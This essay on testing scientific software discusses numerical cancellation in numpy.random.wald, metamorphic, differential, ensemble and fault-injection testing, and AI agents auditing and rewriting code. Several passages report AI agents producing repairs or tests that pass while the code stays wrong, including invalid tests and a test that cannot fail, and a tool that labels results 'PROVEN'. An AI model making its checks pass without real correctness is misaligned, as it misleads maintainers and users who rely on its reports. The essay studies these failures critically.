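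The function takes a mean μ and a scale λ. In an older NumPy release, whose source code the package host Gemfury carries, it works as follows:

1. Draw Z from the standard normal distribution and set Y = μZ².
2. Calculate X = μ + (μ/2λ) × (Y − √(4λY + Y²)).
3. Return X with probability μ/(μ + X), and otherwise return μ²/X.

Step 2 loses accuracy when μ is much larger than λ. The square root is then only slightly larger than Y, so subtracting it from Y cancels most of the correct digits. Multiplying by μ/2λ enlarges the rounding error, and adding μ cancels the leading digits again. The correct result is a small number close to λ/Z².

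With μ = 10^8, λ = 1 and Z = 1, the exact square root is about 100,000,001.99999998. Double-precision numbers of this size are 1.5 × 10^−8 apart, so the computer stores a value 5 × 10^−9 too high. Multiplying by 50 million turns that into an error of about 0.25 in a result that should be 1.

The next table shows this case and two others with the same μ, and the effect of two repairs the agent suggested. In all three cases, step 3 almost always returns X.

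| λ | Z | Correct X | X as computed | Negative values set to 0 | Values raised to the smallest positive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 2 × 10^−308 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 0.350 | −0.426 | 0 | 2 × 10^−308 |

The first repair comes from the agent's August 2025 report, where the agent also mentioned a more stable algorithm as an alternative. The second comes from a September run that Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* reproduces. In that run, the agent noticed zeros and guessed that an intermediate number had become too small for the computer to store.

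Either repair would have made the agent's own test pass. The August test required that no value be negative, and the September test required that every value be positive. But the repaired function would still have returned wrong numbers, and its users would have lost the only visible sign of the error. The 0.745 in the first row is positive, so no test for positive values could have caught it.

Maaz and colleagues traced the fault to cancellation and replaced the calculation with a more stable one. Algebra shows how such a rewrite can work. For example, X also equals

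4μλY / (Y + √(4λY + Y²))²

This version only adds, multiplies and divides positive numbers, so nothing cancels, and it gives the correct value in all three rows. NumPy's maintainers showed that the fix they merged has a relative error nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller than the old code's. The release notes list the fix under version 2.3.4.

The fault probably did little harm. Its relative error grows roughly with the square of μ/λ and is typically below one part in a billion at a ratio of 1,000. Few people are likely to need a ratio of 100 million. NumPy already had tests for the function, including checks that it rejects a mean of zero, but evidently none compared its output with an accurate value at such an extreme ratio.

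### Changing the input in a known way

Metamorphic testing runs a program twice, changing the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks for that effect. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output of either run in advance. For example, replacing x with π − x should leave sin(x) unchanged.

Adding the same constant to every value should not change the variance. The one-pass formula fails this test if the tester adds a billion to 4, 7, 13 and 16. A routine that wrongly divides by n instead of n − 1 passes, because it returns 22.5 both before and after the addition. Multiplying every value by 10 doesn't reveal that mistake either, since the right and wrong variances both become 100 times as large.

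Some transformations reveal an error that others miss, and it can be hard to foresee which will work. Multiplying both settings of numpy.random.wald by the same factor should multiply every draw by that factor, provided the random Z stays the same. Doubling them turns the faulty 0.745 into exactly 1.490, so the old formula passes. This happens because computers store numbers in binary, where doubling changes only the exponent, so every rounding error doubles too. Tripling the settings exposes the fault by giving 2.98 instead of the 2.24 the test requires.

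A correct program can also fail these tests, because the rules hold exactly only in exact arithmetic. If x is 10^−10, rounding changes the computed sine of π − x by about 1.3 parts in a million. A test with a tolerance of one part in ten million might reject a correct sine function.

There is little measured evidence on scientific programs beyond the modest gains on planted faults in Roker's thesis. Most of the expert's work is finding the rules. A statistician can list several rules for the variance in a minute, but a large simulation may have few that anyone is sure of.

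### Running the old and new code together

If a change should not affect the results, the old program's output can serve as the expected answers. Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and reports any difference larger than a set tolerance. The rewrites of MHCflurry, STAR and RustQC's fifteen tools all relied on it.

Coding tools have begun to include a comparison of the old and new versions of a program as a standard step. Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes an add-on to Claude Code that rewrites old programs. It runs both versions on identical inputs, with a declared tolerance for floating-point results, and generates extra edge cases. It also introduces deliberate defects to check that the tests detect them. It then labels the result "PROVEN", "PARTLY PROVEN" or "NOT PROVEN". "PROVEN" overstates the result, because the two versions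 could still differ on inputs that were not tested.

The variance routine shows how much those inputs matter. The results of the one-pass and two-pass formulas differ by more than a relative tolerance of 10^−7 only when the mean is at least roughly 30,000 times the standard deviation. A million random datasets with values between 0 and 100 would almost certainly contain no such case.

The method also preserves old mistakes. For example, comparing the repaired numpy.random.wald with its predecessor at μ = 10^8 would show large differences, all of them improvements. Someone has to explain each difference, and that takes most of the expert time. Ferguson's team had to trace individual reads through two programs to explain theirs.

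### Comparing a change with normal variation

Even a harmless change can greatly alter a climate model's output. The simulated atmosphere is chaotic, so a difference in the fifteenth digit grows into different weather within weeks. An exact comparison of old and new output would reject every change that alters rounding, including a switch to a new compiler.

Ensemble consistency testing compares the statistics of many runs. Developers of the Community Earth System Model, a widely used American climate model, run the accepted version many times, each with a tiny change to the starting temperatures, and record how much the results vary. They then run the changed version a few times and check whether its results fall within that variation.

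If a test checks 100 independent quantities separately, and each has a 5 per cent chance of falling outside its normal range, a correct program will fail at least one check more than 99 per cent of the time. Developers therefore combine related quantities into fewer scores and reject a change only if several scores are unusual.

A faulty routine might slowly add water to a simulated atmosphere, making the total 1.45 per cent too high after 30 days. If the total normally varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, this error is almost five standard deviations, which is large enough for a single run to raise suspicion.

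A fault that adds 0.1 per cent once would be much harder to detect, because it is only a third of a standard deviation. The developers would have to average about 81 runs of the changed model to make it stand out by three standard errors. The method therefore usually requires mainly computing time, although experts must still choose the quantities and the limits. The accepted version is also the standard for comparison, as in differential testing. The NASA team's correction to their Mars clouds would probably have failed this test, because it made the simulated planet wetter and cloudier.

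### Disturbing both programs in the same way

Many scientific programs reach an answer by repeatedly correcting an estimate, and can recover if something goes wrong midway. A rewrite might lose some of this ability and still give the right answers on normal runs. Testers can check for this with fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a number while the program is running and see whether it recovers. This differs from mutation testing, which alters the code.

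Coleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection*, applied this method to GAMESS, a quantum chemistry package with decades of Fortran code. An AI agent had translated some of its lowest-level routines into modern Fortran under supervision, with the package's standard tests run after every change.

GAMESS calculates how electrons are distributed in a molecule. It starts with a guess and calculates the Fock matrix, a table that describes how each electron interacts with the nuclei and the other electrons. It uses the matrix to improve the guess, and repeats the cycle until the guesses barely change. The agent had translated routines that help to calculate the Fock matrix, but had not changed the program that runs the cycle. Coleman and colleagues therefore introduced disturbances at twelve possible points in that program,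 which both versions share, so that each version had the same number changed in the same way at the same moment.

The study used more than 2,200 runs, most of them to explore how GAMESS itself responds to damage. The main comparison used 200 pairs of runs, with damage to either the electron density or the Fock matrix. In all 200 pairs, the original and the AI-modernised code had the same outcome, took the same number of cycles and gave the same final energy to the last binary digit. In 40 of the pairs, the damage led both versions to the same wrong energy without any warning.

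This is good evidence that a careful AI modernisation can preserve a program's behaviour. Agreement to the last digit suggests that the new routines do the same arithmetic in the same order, so the result provides little evidence about rewrites that change the method, such as most speed-ups.

Coleman and colleagues limit their claims to the disturbances, inputs and compiler settings they tried. They tested one program on one machine, using two small molecules. The comparison covered only the main translated file, with the program forced to use one calculation method. They also acknowledge that artificial damage only approximates real hardware faults.

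The other runs uncovered weaknesses in GAMESS that ordinary tests had missed. When four processors worked on one molecule, a change of 6 parts in 100 million on one of them could make the whole program hang, because some processors met the condition for stopping and others did not. A one-line code change, already suggested in a comment in the code, reduced these hangs from 8 in 10 runs to none.

A more worrying result came from storing numbers in fewer bits, which programmers often do to make a program faster. GAMESS still found the right energy with the Fock matrix in 32 bits. But in a 16-bit format that keeps about eight binary digits, it stopped seven cycles early, reported success and gave an energy that was wrong by about 46 kilocalories per mole, when chemists usually aim for an error of about 1. The rounding had hidden the remaining changes between one guess and the next, so the program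 stopped as if it had finished. The S-Plus function gam also stopped too soon because its last step was small.

The study gives no figure for staff time, but it shows that the researchers spent some of it tracing false alarms. When they combined the one-line change with the translated code and repeated 40 runs, 15 differed from the original because the two copies contained different versions of the testing software. After the researchers matched the versions, 17 runs differed because of compiler settings. Once those settings matched too, all 40 runs agreed.

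### AI as an auditor

Projects can also ask an AI model to look for faults in code that people wrote long ago. In June 2026, Ryu, a professor of applied mathematics, told SymPy's developers that he and his students had searched parts of the package with OpenAI's Codex and were surprised to find many fairly simple errors (*AI-assisted SymPy audit*). He said that people had verified every bug and written the report, and that many of them did not seem to be in SymPy's public list.

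The SymPy maintainers were polite but not enthusiastic. Jason Moore pointed out that the project already had 4,690 open issues and invited the group to help fix them. He said SymPy accepts bug reports however people find the bugs, as long as a human communicates with the maintainers. Oscar Benjamin thought many of the bugs were probably already known, and that some would sound simple but be hard to fix. He also said SymPy was receiving more AI-written pull requests than reviewers could manage, and that most pull requests from newcomers got no reply. He was happier to review a pull request if someone else had already vouched for it.

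SciPy developer Ilhan Polat, who had translated a large amount of old Fortran by hand, had a better experience using AI models to check his own code. In the mailing-list discussion that Cournapeau started, Polat wrote that he could now scan his translations with the models and find his errors "extremely quickly", and that he wished he had had them while translating. As an example of their progress, he described a model that traced a problem to a line where the Fortran read beyond the end of an array, then offered to fix the translation. He gave no count of errors found or of false alarms, but he is well placed to judge the models' reports because he wrote the code and can dismiss a bad one in seconds.

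Someone who audits many projects at once lacks this advantage. The forum thread *Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions (575+ confirmed so far)* describes a project that searches the compiled parts of Python packages, mainly for memory leaks and crashes. Its author has found that maintainers differ over what is worth fixing, so he lists what the tools find and lets them choose. One of his most successful agents looks at a recent fix and searches for similar unfixed mistakes. That approach might suit numerical code, where an unstable formula often appears in several variants.

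Auditing can also help the researchers who use a library. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) presents a tool that checks research scripts for 66 kinds of mistake. Many concern machine learning, such as data leakage, where information from the test data slips into training. This happens if, for example, a researcher rescales all her data by its overall mean before setting some aside for testing. Claude models wrote the questions used to check each script, and a small model on the user's own computer answers them. Scanning a file takes 1 to 2.5 minutes.

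On hand-labelled notebooks, the tool found every case of one common type of leakage, and 65 per cent of its warnings were correct. It found only 18 per cent of the cases of a second type and none of a third. On code from published papers, another Claude model judged between 54 and 62 per cent of the tool's warnings to be correct. Only 24 per cent of warnings about the most serious mistakes were correct.

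Reducing false alarms can also remove real findings. Over three rounds of improvement on one set of papers, Samsonau cut false alarms from 408 to 45, but valid findings also fell, from 116 to 85. A maintainer with thousands of open issues would not read 400 false alarms to find 31 more mistakes, though a researcher with one script might.

### Whether AI removes more errors than it adds

Optimists argue that agents will make scientific libraries more accurate. Old packages contain many faults that nobody has had time to look for. At the prices Maaz and colleagues paid, an agent can search a package for about $55 and repeat the search at every release, which no team of volunteers could do. The evidence supports the first step of this argument, because even a model from August 2025 found real bugs in mature packages.

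However, maintainers still have to fix the bugs that an audit finds. By the time of their paper, Maaz and colleagues had sent maintainers five of the agent's 984 reports, and maintainers had merged three fixes. More have followed, but each report takes about an hour of review before a maintainer sees it. Adding 100 good reports to a list of 4,690 may change nothing for users.

The balance also depends on what else agents do. Suppose that developers merge F AI-written repairs of old faults and N other AI-written changes, such as new features and speed-ups. Yu, Cao and colleagues found about a fifth of accepted patches wrong. If, pessimistically, each wrong repair adds a new fault, and a share h of the other changes does the same, then

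net faults removed = 0.8F − 0.2F − hN = 0.6F − hN

If h is 5 per cent, AI improves the library as long as there are fewer than 12 other changes for every repair. If h is 20 per cent, the limit is 3. Nobody has measured h for numerical code, and the mix of changes surely differs between projects.

Simply counting faults also gives every fault equal weight. A fault that has survived for twenty years in a popular library probably affects only rare inputs, because users would otherwise have noticed it. A new fault may affect common inputs, because users haven't yet had time to notice it. Removing ten faults like the one in numpy.random.wald might not make up for adding one that biases a common regression by 2 per cent.

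No study seems to have counted both the errors that AI changes removed and the errors they added in the same library. AI could well remove more errors than it adds in a project whose maintainers point agents mainly at old faults and have time to check the repairs. There is little evidence either way for a project that is short of reviewers and accepts many AI-written features.

### When the author and the checker share a mistake

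Some also argue that AI can check its own work. If one agent writes a change, a second writes the tests and a third reviews it, an error has to get past all of them. The usual objection is that similar models may make similar mistakes.

Suppose an agent's tests miss 20 of every 100 errors, and a reviewing agent also misses 20 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, only 4 errors get past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the errors that the tests miss, all 20 do. The real number is presumably between 4 and 20, but the two miss rates alone are not enough to calculate it.

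Several examples support the worry that an agent's own tests can pass when its code is wrong. If the agent that proposed a repair to numpy.random.wald had made it and rerun its own test, the test would have passed. Ferguson's agent wrote incorrect methods and invalid tests that those methods passed. The test that Maaz and colleagues print for the Easter bug ignores every error raised inside it, including its own failed checks, so it can't fail on any date. In another run, the agent noticed that it had made the same kind of mistake, removed it and then found a bug.

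Scicode-lint scored 97.7 per cent on test files that Claude models had written, but only 54 to 62 per cent of its warnings on real code were correct. The two figures measure slightly different things, and Samsonau attributes the gap to the difference between tidy examples and real scripts. Still, a developer who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the tool. Claude also judged the warnings on real code, so shared mistakes could affect those figures too. The 65 per cent on hand-labelled notebooks is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one kind of error.

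Yu, Cao and colleagues' study, in which GPT-5 wrote the extra tests, provides evidence on the other side. If GPT-5 overlooked its own errors more than other models' errors, its tests should have rejected a smaller share of its own patches. They rejected 25 per cent of GPT-5's passing patches, 22 per cent of Claude 4.5 Opus's and 29 per cent of Claude 4 Sonnet's, so there is no obvious bias towards its own. A model can evidently find many of its own errors when asked to try to break a patch.

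That comparison has two weaknesses. The tests had to agree with the developers' own fix, but an agent writing new library code usually has no correct version to refer to. The comparison also leaves out errors that GPT-5 missed both as author and as tester, which are the errors that matter here.

Using models from different companies might help, as MHCflurry's developers believe it did. But these models all learned from many of the same textbooks, some of which recommend the one-pass variance formula. To measure how much the models' mistakes overlap, researchers could plant known numerical faults in a library and have several models review it. Of the faults that one model misses, they could compare the share that a second model also misses with the share that a numerical analyst misses.
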